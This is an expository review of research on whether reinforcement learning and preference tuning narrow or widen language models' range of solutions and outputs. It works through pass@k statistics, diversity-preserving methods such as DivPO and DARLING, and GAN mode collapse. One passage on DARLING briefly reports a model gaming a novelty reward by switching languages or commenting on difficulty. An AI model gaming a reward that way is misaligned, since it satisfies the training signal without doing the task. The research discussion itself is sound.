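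To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, each model had 25 problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the base model's reasoning was sound on five of six such problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model's was sound on four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base models' lead.

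Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR produces no fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. As further evidence, they took 16 of the trained model's solutions to each of two AIME problems and calculated their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token, under the base model. Their perplexity was about as low as that of the base model's more probable solutions.

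This is weaker evidence than the sampling results, both because it covers only two problems and because an average over tokens can hide one very improbable step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but the base model will almost never write the solution.

The decline in pass@k was hard to avoid. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 attempts per training problem instead of 8 helped only slightly. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's didn't close the gap either, so reduced randomness in sampling didn't fully explain it. A weak KL penalty (0.001) left first-attempt accuracy about the same but made success within 128 attempts much less likely, the opposite of its expected effect in theory.

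Training on another model's solutions had a different effect. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions by its much stronger R1 model, and the resulting model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. This fits the theory of SFT, in which the examples supply outputs the model would hardly ever have sampled. The limit Yue and colleagues describe therefore applies to RLVR and not to post-training in general.

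### What happens before the first success

A pass@k curve averages over problems, so it can fall even if training makes some problems newly solvable. Wu and colleagues therefore tracked individual questions. In their benchmark totals, more questions lost a verified success after training than gained one. Some of their RLVR-trained models also chose tokens less predictably while their final answers became more concentrated, so higher token entropy doesn't guarantee that a model reaches more answers.

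We can state exactly why reinforcement learning has trouble with problems that a model almost never solves. Suppose training makes N attempts at a problem, and let pₜ be the chance that attempt t succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. Then:

P(at least one success) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

Until the first success, every attempt at this problem earns the same reward, so training proceeds exactly as it would if the problem had no correct answer. If the sum is 0.001, there is at least a 99.9% chance that training produces the same model it would have produced with the correct answer marked wrong.

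With 20 passes over the training problems and 8 attempts at each problem per pass, N is 160. A model whose success rate on a problem stays at 1% has an 80% chance of solving it at least once during training. At a rate of one in a million, the chance is about 0.016%.

However, the bound depends on the model's chance of success at each point in training, and learning from other problems can raise that chance above the base model's.

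### Small gains at many steps

By the end of the earlier 20-step example, the model got each step right 70% of the time and the complete solution about 0.08% of the time. If more practice raises each step to 95%, and the steps are independent, the chance of a complete solution rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The model then needs 7 attempts for a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once, down from about 3,750.

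Someone who could make 4,000 attempts would call this reweighting. But for a problem with 60 such steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about one in two billion to 4.6%. The original model would need about six billion attempts for a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once, and the improved one would need 64. This is expansion at any realistic number of samples, although the model has learned no new kind of step.

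Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this mechanism with invented algebra tasks involving moves on a number line written in code, settings of a simplified Enigma machine, knitting instructions and turns of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with RLVR on 12,800 single operations and no combined problems, then tested them on 800 problems that combined two to five operations.

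The researchers selected the test problems that a starting model had failed 128 times in a row. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these problems at least once in eight attempts, and their average success rate on the problems they solved was about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps also predicted its accuracy on the combined problem well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

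This is good evidence that RLVR can make unpractised problems solvable at small sampling budgets, but weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim that the models gained capabilities they had lacked. A model that fails 128 times could still have a success rate as high as 2.3%. In the paper's illustration, the chance of completing each of five steps rises from 30% to 70%, which raises the chance of a full solution from 0.24% to 17%. But a model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 95% chance in about 1,230. Most of the starting models were also already instruction-tuned, so the experiment mostly compares two stages of post-training.

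Wang and colleagues cite other experiments that also found large gains in pass@k. Some trained models on simple skills and tested them on combinations, and others used number puzzles such as Countdown. These results may disagree with Yue and colleagues' partly because artificial tasks consist of a few operations that a model can practise directly during training. A competition problem may need an idea that practising the other steps won't supply. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model already gets 19 right every time, more practice on those 19 can't help it find the remaining one, which it finds with a probability of one in a million.

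Losses multiply in the same way. In the algebra experiment, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some individual operations they had mastered.

Longer training gives losses as well as gains more time to build up, so it isn't enough by itself to expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* credits longer training with some expansion, but in a run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling while first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%.

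Recent results by frontier models on open mathematical problems may involve many small gains of this kind. But outside researchers can't test whether the base models could have solved the same problems, because they don't have access to those base models.

### Updates that can only sharpen

A fall in pass@256 may partly result from how RLVR distributes its updates among problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that most updates go to problems the model can already solve, so they narrow its output distribution without helping it solve new ones. The model could then gain new abilities on some problems while pass@256 still falls because of larger declines on others.

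Their argument starts from the pass@k formula. If a problem's success rate is p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate:

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

The rate at which pass@256 rises with p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. RLVR often samples eight attempts per problem, so one success suggests that p is about 1/8. At that value, pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Making the model more reliable on this problem can therefore raise its first-attempt accuracy with almost no effect on pass@256.

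The argument is right about most problems that produce a success, but not all of them can be counted as solved. Suppose the training set includes 1,000 problems that the model solves 0.2% of the time. In one pass with eight attempts per problem, about 16 of them will produce at least one success, even though each has only a 40% chance of being solved within 256 attempts. These successes are the most important for RLVR to reward, because they are its only direct evidence of how to solve such problems.

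The paper's statistical model allows for this. It starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, then updates on the eight results. The expected benefit to pass@256 is 8.73 units for a problem with no successes and 0.27 for a problem with one, so problems with no successes account for about 97% of the total benefit.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes, with no KL penalty. The share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so a growing share of the training went to problems with little room for improvement. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems continued to rise, from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on a separate validation set levelled off at about 72%.

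On two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, the last three quarters of training (passes 5 to 20) raised average first-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%. Over the same period, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

### How many problems did training add?

Chen and colleagues also tracked 976 problems from Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. The base model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and failed the other 265 every time. After two passes of training, the model solved 70 of the 265. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711. Chen and colleagues present the gains as evidence that RLVR extends what a model can solve.

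Some of these changes are sampling noise, because a model can fail a problem 256 times and still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% on it. If a problem's success rate did not change and the two evaluations produced one success in total, that success would be equally likely to occur in either evaluation. Of the 38 gains that remained at the end, 21 are based on a single success.

The losses are more convincing than the gains. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so 152 losses against 38 gains is strong evidence of a net decline. The base model had also solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times, so chance is unlikely to explain most of those 32 losses.

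Only three of the final gains have as much support, with at least five successes each. If a problem's success rate stays near 1%, there is about a 0.9% chance of seeing no successes in one evaluation and at least five in the next. If 100 to 200 of the 976 problems had rates near 1%, we would expect one or two such cases by chance. One of the three problems had at least ten successes, which is very hard to explain by chance. Even for that problem, the evidence only shows a rise from below about 1.2% to roughly 4% or more, and the base model might also have solved it in a few thousand attempts.

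The paper also reports that 134 of the 265 problems (51%) became solvable at one or more of six checkpoints. But six evaluations give the models 1,536 attempts instead of 256. A model with a constant success rate of 0.05% would have a 54% chance of solving a problem at least once in that many attempts. Repeated successes at the same checkpoint are better evidence, and 11 of the problems were solved five or more times at a single checkpoint.

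A stronger test would give the base model many more attempts at each problem that seemed newly solvable. If it failed all 100,000 attempts at a problem, its success rate there would probably be below 0.003%, and a 4% rate after training would be a gain of more than a thousandfold.

### Training on problems with no correct attempts

If training on solved problems causes the decline, training only on unsolved ones should prevent it. Chen and colleagues tested this by training the model only on problems it solved a particular number of times in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the decline could grow with the number of successes.

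A model can learn from eight wrong answers. In this training set-up, a correct attempt earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so each of the eight lowers the probability of what the model wrote. That probability has to go to other outputs. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that it goes mainly to alternatives to which the model already gave a fairly high probability.

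Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to one wrong answer, 9% to another and 1% to the correct one. If training lowers the first answer to 10% and the other two stay in the same ratio, the correct answer rises from 1% to 9%. Its chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts goes from 8% to 53%, although the model never received a reward for it.

Penalizing wrong answers only reweights a model's existing outputs, which limits how much it can help. If penalties remove 99.9% of a model's probability and the remaining outputs keep their proportions, each of them becomes 1,000 times as likely. A correct solution at one in a billion would rise only to one in a million. Penalties can therefore help a model reach correct solutions that aren't too rare, but they can't single out a very rare one from the other outputs the model hasn't tried.

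A model that fails a problem in all eight attempts can often solve it with more attempts. Chen and colleagues calculate that a problem the model has a 99% chance of solving within 256 attempts still produces no successes in eight attempts 87% of the time. Training on these problems may therefore raise pass@256 mostly by preserving solutions that the base model could already find.

The researchers turn the idea into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by its expected benefit to pass@16. About 67% of the weight goes to problems with no successes in eight attempts, 23% to those with one, 7% to those with two and 2% to those with three. The method skips problems with four or more successes and reduces the reward for correct answers to 0.3. The table compares it with the base model and with ordinary REINFORCE.

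| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, gated | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The gated model keeps most of the usual gain in first-attempt accuracy without the usual loss at 256 attempts, which is useful for anyone who draws many samples. But this is weak evidence that the model can solve problems its base model could not, because its pass@256 is practically the same as the base model's on three of the four benchmarks.

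The exception is the 10-point gain on AIME 2025. That test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three more problems solved, in a single training run. A simpler method that only skipped problems the model had solved in all eight attempts solved two more. Lucky guesses could also account for some of the gain. If a model spread its wrong answers evenly over the 1,000 possible ones, 256 attempts at each of the 14 problems that the base model missed would give about three correct answers. Real wrong answers are less evenly spread, but a method that makes them more varied could raise the score without improving reasoning.

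### Why rarely solved problems disappear

GRPO scores each attempt against its group's average, so it learns nothing directly from a group in which all eight attempts fail. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) starts from this to explain pass@k inversion, in which training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k.

The explanation applies mainly to problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight sampled answers contain no correct one. Until a correct answer is sampled, updates from other problems keep changing the weights the model uses for this one. The rare solution may become so improbable that training never samples it. Zhou adds that a higher temperature should not recover such a solution, which is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found when they tried to restore coverage that way and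 failed.

The experiments support this less firmly than the paper suggests. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Average first-attempt accuracy on the test set rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between the three runs. On the easier MATH-500, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%. Pass@k therefore does not always decline at large k, although it did on every benchmark in the study by Yue and colleagues.

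A separate set of 3,000 problems was meant to show where the losses occur. The paper reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 problems from the rarely solved group, but its appendix gives an average of 201 lost problems across all groups combined. The two figures can't both be right if they count the same thing. The arithmetic of small groups still makes the explanation plausible, but these counts can't confirm it.

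Zhou also tried to protect the problems at risk. When the base model failed a problem in all eight trial attempts, Zhou ignored the reward and used a KL penalty to keep the model's answers close to the base model's. Pass@256 on Omni-MATH rose to 73.0%, 3.9 points above the base model, with gains in all three runs. The paper describes the method as preserving old solutions rather than discovering new ones. But the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did, so there was some net expansion at that budget. The improvement may have spread from the problems on which the model was trained with the reward, as in the example with 20 steps.

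### Fewer structures and unchanged error signals

RLVR also makes a model's solutions to a single problem more alike. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with two RLVR algorithms and sampled 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems. Variety in wording, meaning and logical relations fell steadily, even with the algorithm designed to encourage exploration.

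They then grouped solutions by recurring mathematical phrases. For most problems, the solutions converged to two to four groups. The convergence was stronger on problems from the training set, 45% of which had at most two groups, compared with 22% of other problems. This fits the idea that repeated updates on the same problems keep narrowing the solutions after the model has learned to solve them. But the groups are based on wording, so two groups may use the same method, and one group may contain several methods.

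Researchers can also look for new abilities inside the network. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the internal vectors of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes for one type of error scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 RLVR checkpoints, with no clear trend. Other probes could tell early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer, but hardly at all during the reasoning. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes the model's outputs but not its internal representation of errors.

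The conclusion is reasonable for this narrow signal, but it doesn't show that training added no ability. The study includes no model from before RLVR, because its earliest checkpoint had already been through 200 steps. First-attempt accuracy rose by only 3.3 points over the checkpoints, which leaves little improvement to explain. In an additional test, probes in an earlier layer scored 0.98, so the signal had almost no room to improve there. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The researchers take this as proof that the knowledge was already there, but the gain is about three problems out of 128, too few to support either conclusion.

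## Can post-training be designed to widen the range?

Ordinary post-training usually narrows a model's output, but the cause could be particular objectives and data rather than post-training itself. Researchers can test this by changing the objectives and data. If some method matches the quality of ordinary post-training and keeps at least as much variety as the base model, the narrowing isn't inherent to post-training. Few experiments meet this standard, because most start from a model that has already been post-trained. A gain in variety over such a model may only restore what earlier training removed.

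### Preferring the rarer of two good answers

DPO normally trains on the best and worst of several sampled responses. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept DPO's loss but changed how the pairs are chosen. Their method, DivPO, samples responses, scores them with a reward model, and forms one group from those near the top of the score range and another from those near the bottom. A setting, ρ, fixes how wide the groups are. DivPO then uses the rarest response in the top group as the preferred one and the most common response in the bottom group as the rejected one. Rarity can be measured by a response's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by using another language model as a judge.

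At its optimum, reward training with a KL penalty leaves two equally good answers with the same odds relative to each other as in the original model. DivPO instead shifts those odds towards the rarer answer. Its online version samples a new pool of answers from the current model at every step, so an answer that has become common stops being preferred.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and job, in a fixed data format. The last column here is the reported shares multiplied by the number of valid outputs.

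| Model | Valid outputs in 10,000 | Different first names per valid output | Different first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4,551 | 30% | about 1,390 |
| After online DPO | 9,999 | 12% | about 1,160 |
| After online DivPO | 9,980 | 52% | about 5,190 |

The paper's headline gain of 45.6% over online DPO is in percentage points, averaged over names, cities and jobs (54.1 against 8.5). The share of distinct names also exaggerates the damage from DPO, because names repeat more as a sample grows and the original model produced fewer than half as many valid outputs as the DPO model. The number of distinct names fell by 16%, while their share fell by 62%. DivPO's gain remains after correcting for this, because the original model could have produced at most about 3,040 distinct names with as many valid outputs as DivPO. But training used only this one prompt, so the result doesn't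 show that the model became more varied on other requests.

A second task is better evidence of that. The model listed five words for a story with a given title, and was tested on 1,000 titles not in the training set. At ρ = 30%, DivPO produced 13.6% more different words than the original Instruct model and 74.6% more than DPO, with a reward score 6.4% below DPO's. The original Instruct model then wrote full stories from these word lists. The stories for each title contained an average of 814 different words with DivPO's lists, 708 with DPO's and 766 with the Instruct model's own.

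DivPO drew all its new variety from the model's own samples, so it is exploration followed by reweighting. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test the Llama base model, so it's unclear whether DivPO exceeded the base model's variety or recovered part of it. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer explicitly try to recover that variety in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (2026). They sample from both the base and the instruct model, have the instruct model rewrite the base model's responses, filter the results for safety and quality, and build DPO pairs that favour responses adding variety.

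### Multiplying quality by novelty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, include novelty in the reward. Their method, DARLING, draws eight responses to a prompt and uses a classifier to decide which ones mean the same thing. A response's novelty is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its novelty.

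Suppose that five of eight attempts at a math problem are correct by a common method, one is correct by a rare method and two are wrong. The common solutions differ from three of the seven others, so each earns 3/7, while the rare one earns 1. Training then compares each reward with the group's average:

| Attempt | Reward minus average, quality only | Reward minus average, DARLING |
|---|---|---|
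| Common correct method (five attempts) | +0.25 each | +0.04 each |
| Rare correct method (one attempt) | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Wrong (two attempts) | −0.75 each | −0.39 each |

When the reward is based on quality alone, the common method gets five times as much total reinforcement as the rare one, which is how a small lead grows until the outputs collapse onto one method. With DARLING, the rare method gets more than three times as much as the common one.

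This also changes where training settles. If two answers have quality scores of 1 and 0.9 and there is no KL penalty, their rewards are equal when the better answer has a probability of about 53%, because an answer's average novelty is 1 minus its own probability. Under an ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.01, the same gap in quality multiplies the better answer's odds by about 22,000. The 53% balance holds only if the classifier counts the two answers as different.

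For general requests, the researchers trained Llama Instruct models and tested them on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many valid answers. They measured quality by win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 70B | Distinct answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| After GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
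| After DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING preserved the smaller model's variety and raised the larger one's by 44%, with higher quality than GRPO in both cases. Both comparisons are with post-trained models. The test also resembles the training signal, because DARLING's classifier was trained on the human annotations collected for NoveltyBench. Lee and colleagues found that training can improve a model's diversity score from the judge used in training without improving its score from an independent judge, so a separate check would be valuable here.

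The math experiment is a stronger test, since it starts from a true base model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. These are the percentages of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts:

| Test | Base | GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 47.4 | 53.3 | 62.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.1 | 26.7 | 39.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 71.1 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 55.1 | 63.2 | 68.3 |
| Average | 50.2 | 53.4 | 61.0 |

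First-attempt accuracy also rose, from 14.3% for the base model to 23.4% with GRPO and 26.9% with DARLING. The training set contained no worked solutions, so the model found the extra correct answers through exploration, perhaps by recombining steps it could already produce. Boundary gating mostly kept the success rate over many attempts at the base model's level, while DARLING raised it above that level on all four tests.

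How far the trained model exceeded the base model is less certain. The 15-point gain on AIME is four or five problems out of 30, and the gain on OlympiadBench, a much larger test, is only 3.3 points. Lucky guesses may also account for some of the gains. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p cutoff of 0.95, and the base model might have solved more problems with looser settings. Still, among these methods, this is the clearest case of post-training beating a base model on both quality and reach at a stated budget.

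The results depend on how novelty is defined. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, first-attempt accuracy fell below GRPO's. The model often earned the reward by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was.

### Separating entropy from the pull of the starting model

A different approach leaves the reward alone and splits the KL penalty. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy, H(p, p₀), minus the entropy, H(p). The cross-entropy is high when the trained model writes text that the starting model finds improbable. Normally β multiplies both terms. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the entropy its own weight, α:

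J = average reward + α H(p) − β H(p, p₀)

When α = β, this is the ordinary objective. Making α larger than β adds the entropy bonus that GX-Chen and colleagues analysed, with weight α − β, so the optimum divides the rewards by α instead of β.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one answer to another and the starting model assigns them equal probability. At the optimum, the odds in favor of the preferred answer are 4^(1/α) to 1. At α = 0.1, a common value of β, that is about a million to 1. At α = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as the split among the annotators.

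Proportional odds aren't always desirable. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in their dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise, which a proportional model would reproduce. They found that intermediate values of α worked best. In their math experiment, α was only 1.2 times β, a setting that still turns an 80–20 preference into odds of about 100,000:1.

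They tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with this method and with DPO, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Across nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, their method gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's sampling temperature. When DPO could also use truncation rules such as top-p, their method still gave a better trade-off on six of the nine. On the hardest GSM8K problems, it needed 84 samples to match DPO's success rate with 128, but DPO did better on easy and medium problems.

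The model's output also stayed readable at settings where raising DPO's temperature produced nonsense. Slocum and colleagues attribute this to their optimum, which flattens the probabilities of whole texts and so preserves their ranking. But preserving the ranking doesn't rule out mostly nonsense output, because a vast number of individually improbable nonsense texts can together take most of the probability. A likelier explanation is that the training pairs contain only readable responses, so training flattens the odds among those and hardly affects nonsense.

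These results show that a developer can preserve more variety than DPO does, but they don't show a gain over a pretrained model. Even the "base model" in the paper's calibration test is a Mistral model after SFT. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy subject to a minimum level of quality.

### Training on a whole distribution of answers

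SFT can teach variety directly if its examples are varied. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Yiming Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match the ideal output distribution on tasks where that distribution is known. If the task is to pick a random digit, the target would be 10% for each digit. But nobody can specify the ideal distribution for a task like writing a good poem.

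Sorensen and colleagues' Spectrum Tuning learns from samples instead. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's survey answers or draws from a bell curve. The loss counts only the outputs. The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can narrow the spread to match the earlier examples. The method drops the description from a fifth of the sequences and makes only one pass over the data, since repeated passes would encourage memorisation.

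The researchers trained three base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on tasks from data sources not used in training. In 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks, the tuned model had a lower loss on the real answers than its base model 14 times and tied once. But its accuracy was about the same in ten, better in three and worse in two.

On the World Values Survey, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an average loss of 1.50 as a base model, 4.10 after official instruction tuning and 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 22%, 1.7% and 26% for the answer a person gave. Accuracy was between 40% and 43% for all three models. The official tuning put far too much probability on one option, while Spectrum Tuning distributed probability slightly better than the base model did.

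This is a modest improvement on a true base model, and it comes from outside data, in the form of answers collected from people and other sources. Because the test sources were new, the model must have learned to match distributions in general, not just to give particular answers. Stance-distribution matching also uses a target distribution, but the developer has to choose it. On free-text tasks, Spectrum Tuning mostly tied with the base models, with four better results and one worse. Sorensen and colleagues also report that their models often cover more valid outputs than base models. Part of that gain may come from producing fewer invalid outputs.

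The experiment shows that further training can improve the spread of a base model's answers. Because the training data contained no ordinary assistant dialogues, the experiment doesn't show that the full process of training a chatbot can do the same.

### Why larger models may lose more

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* uses ordinary instruction data. It first compares stories written by the official base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A language model labelled eight features of each story, including its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers measured variety as the entropy of the labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones, except that variety stayed roughly constant across sizes when the tuned Llama models were asked for several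 stories in one response.

The proposed explanation is that larger models imitate the narrow fine-tuning data more closely. In the researchers' training runs, models that fitted this data better produced less varied output, and adding more of it reduced variety further. A second experiment used about 200,000 synthetic stories each time and changed only the number of topics they covered (5, 14 or 48). After ordinary SFT, the model's topics were more varied when the data's topics were. Karouzos and colleagues attributed part of Olmo's collapse to narrow data from two teacher models, and this experiment gives cleaner evidence that narrow data is enough to cause a collapse.

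The effect of size is less clear in a controlled comparison. Official models of different sizes may receive different post-training, so the researchers also trained their own models with one recipe. These are the entropies for stories:

| Parameters | Base | Ordinary SFT | Loss from SFT | Annotation-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 | 7.67 |
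| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 | 8.30 |

The two larger models lose more variety than the smallest, but the variety of the SFT models doesn't decline steadily with size. Results from three small models can't confirm or refute a trend seen in the official releases up to 72 billion parameters.

### Protecting the choice of subject

The last column of the table shows the paper's remedy. During pre-training, each passage follows short tags written by another language model, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "LOCATION: Baghdad". The network thus learns to predict what a passage might be about and then to write it.

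Each fine-tuning example has a prompt, tags and a response, but the loss excludes nearly all the tag tokens. The model therefore learns to write a good response on a given subject without being directly trained to prefer the subjects in the fine-tuning data. When it answers a user, it first samples some tags and then writes a response that fits them.

Ignoring the tags in the loss doesn't guarantee that their distribution is preserved, because training on the responses changes weights that also produce the tags. In the 2.5-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the tags barely changed, from 8.27 in the base model pre-trained with tags to 8.30 after fine-tuning, but in the two smaller models it fell by about 0.6. Compared with an ordinary base model, the largest anchored model avoided about 85% of the usual drop in diversity, while its average benchmark accuracy was almost the same as with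 ordinary SFT (62.3% against 62.4%).

The method preserves variety from pre-training but does not exceed it. It also requires a change to pre-training. When the 1-billion-parameter model had ordinary pre-training, the same fine-tuning reached an entropy of only 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method. The tags must also be present when the model answers. Without them, the 2.5-billion-parameter model's entropy dropped to 7.01, close to that of ordinary SFT.

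Varied subjects also don't guarantee good stories. In one sample from an anchored model, printed in the paper, crime soars, medicine declines and the cities "grew strange", with little to connect these events. The paper reports that anchored models achieve a better trade-off between variety and judged quality than models trained with ordinary SFT, but models this small can easily produce incoherent text.

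### Variety that the methods don't protect

All these methods did well on the measures their developers chose. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined two features of stories that standard scores miss, the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Variety in both collapsed even in models trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to a preference signal that implicitly favours some arcs and openings, which training exploits and amplifies. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticises earlier research for tracking repeated words or embedding distances without specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving.

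This could happen with DARLING's formula. Suppose the classifier groups stories by plot and ignores mood. A hopeful and a bleak version of the same plot then get the same novelty score, so their rewards differ only by quality. If the reward model scores hopeful endings slightly higher, training favours them within every plot. The model could end up writing many different plots that all end happily, and still get a high novelty score.

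An entropy bonus doesn't depend on a classifier, but a model can earn it just by varying its wording. Annotation anchoring could in principle protect emotional arcs if the tags described them, but the current tags describe separate passages, and an arc runs through a whole story. A developer would have to label whole stories before pre-training, and so decide that emotional arcs matter before seeing them collapse.

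## Do image generators behave the same way?

Researchers were studying mode collapse in generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator, years before preference-tuned chatbots appeared. In a GAN, a generator network turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish those images from real photographs. Mode collapse occurs when the generator learns to fool the discriminator with only a few kinds of image. This happens without any post-training, so a model's original training can produce a narrow range of outputs.

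### Counting images by their duplicates

Images vary continuously, so two samples almost never match pixel for pixel. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for near-duplicates instead. They generated a batch of images, had a program flag the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any were duplicates. The method relies on the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. If a generator makes N equally likely images, the chance of at least one duplicate in m draws is about:

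1 − exp(−m² / (2N))

A standard GAN trained on celebrity faces produced duplicates in at least half of its batches of about 400 images. Squaring the batch size gives a rough estimate of 160,000 different images, while the formula gives about 115,000 if the chance of a duplicate is exactly 50%. Batches of 640 had duplicates 90% of the time, which implies about 89,000 different images, so the rough estimate has the right order of magnitude. The training set was larger, with more than 200,000 photographs. The GAN had not simply memorised these, because even the photographs closest to the duplicated faces looked different from them.

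Variety also differed by subject. For a GAN trained on small pictures in ten categories, a sample of about 500 aeroplane images had an even chance of containing a duplicate, compared with only 50 for cars. Squaring these sample sizes gives estimates of about 250,000 distinct aeroplane images and 2,500 distinct car images.

The test can badly underestimate a generator's range if some images are much more likely than others. Suppose one image has a probability of 10% and the rest of the probability is spread over billions of others. A batch of 20 would contain that image at least twice about 61% of the time, which would suggest a range of only 400. The test estimates 1/Σpᵢ², an effective number that gives common outputs more weight than the exponential of the entropy does. Arora and Zhang call their result the support size, but it barely reflects how many rare images a model can make.

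### What a small discriminator can miss

The test followed a theoretical result that if the discriminator has n parameters, a generator limited to roughly (n log n)/ε² images can come within ε of the best possible training score. A small discriminator can apply only a limited range of checks, and a large enough sample of realistic images passes them almost as well as the full distribution would. Beyond that number of images, adding variety barely improves the generator's score.

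Arora and Zhang tested this in practice by training GANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The variety of the outputs grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. They describe the experiment as crude, but it suggests that the network that scores the outputs can limit their variety, as can the network that generates them.

The reward models used in post-training usually encourage variety even less, because they score each image separately. A generator that made the same top-scoring image every time would get the maximum reward.

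### Noise, guidance and entropy

Most recent text-to-image systems use diffusion or flow models. In a common version, pre-training mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions t:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

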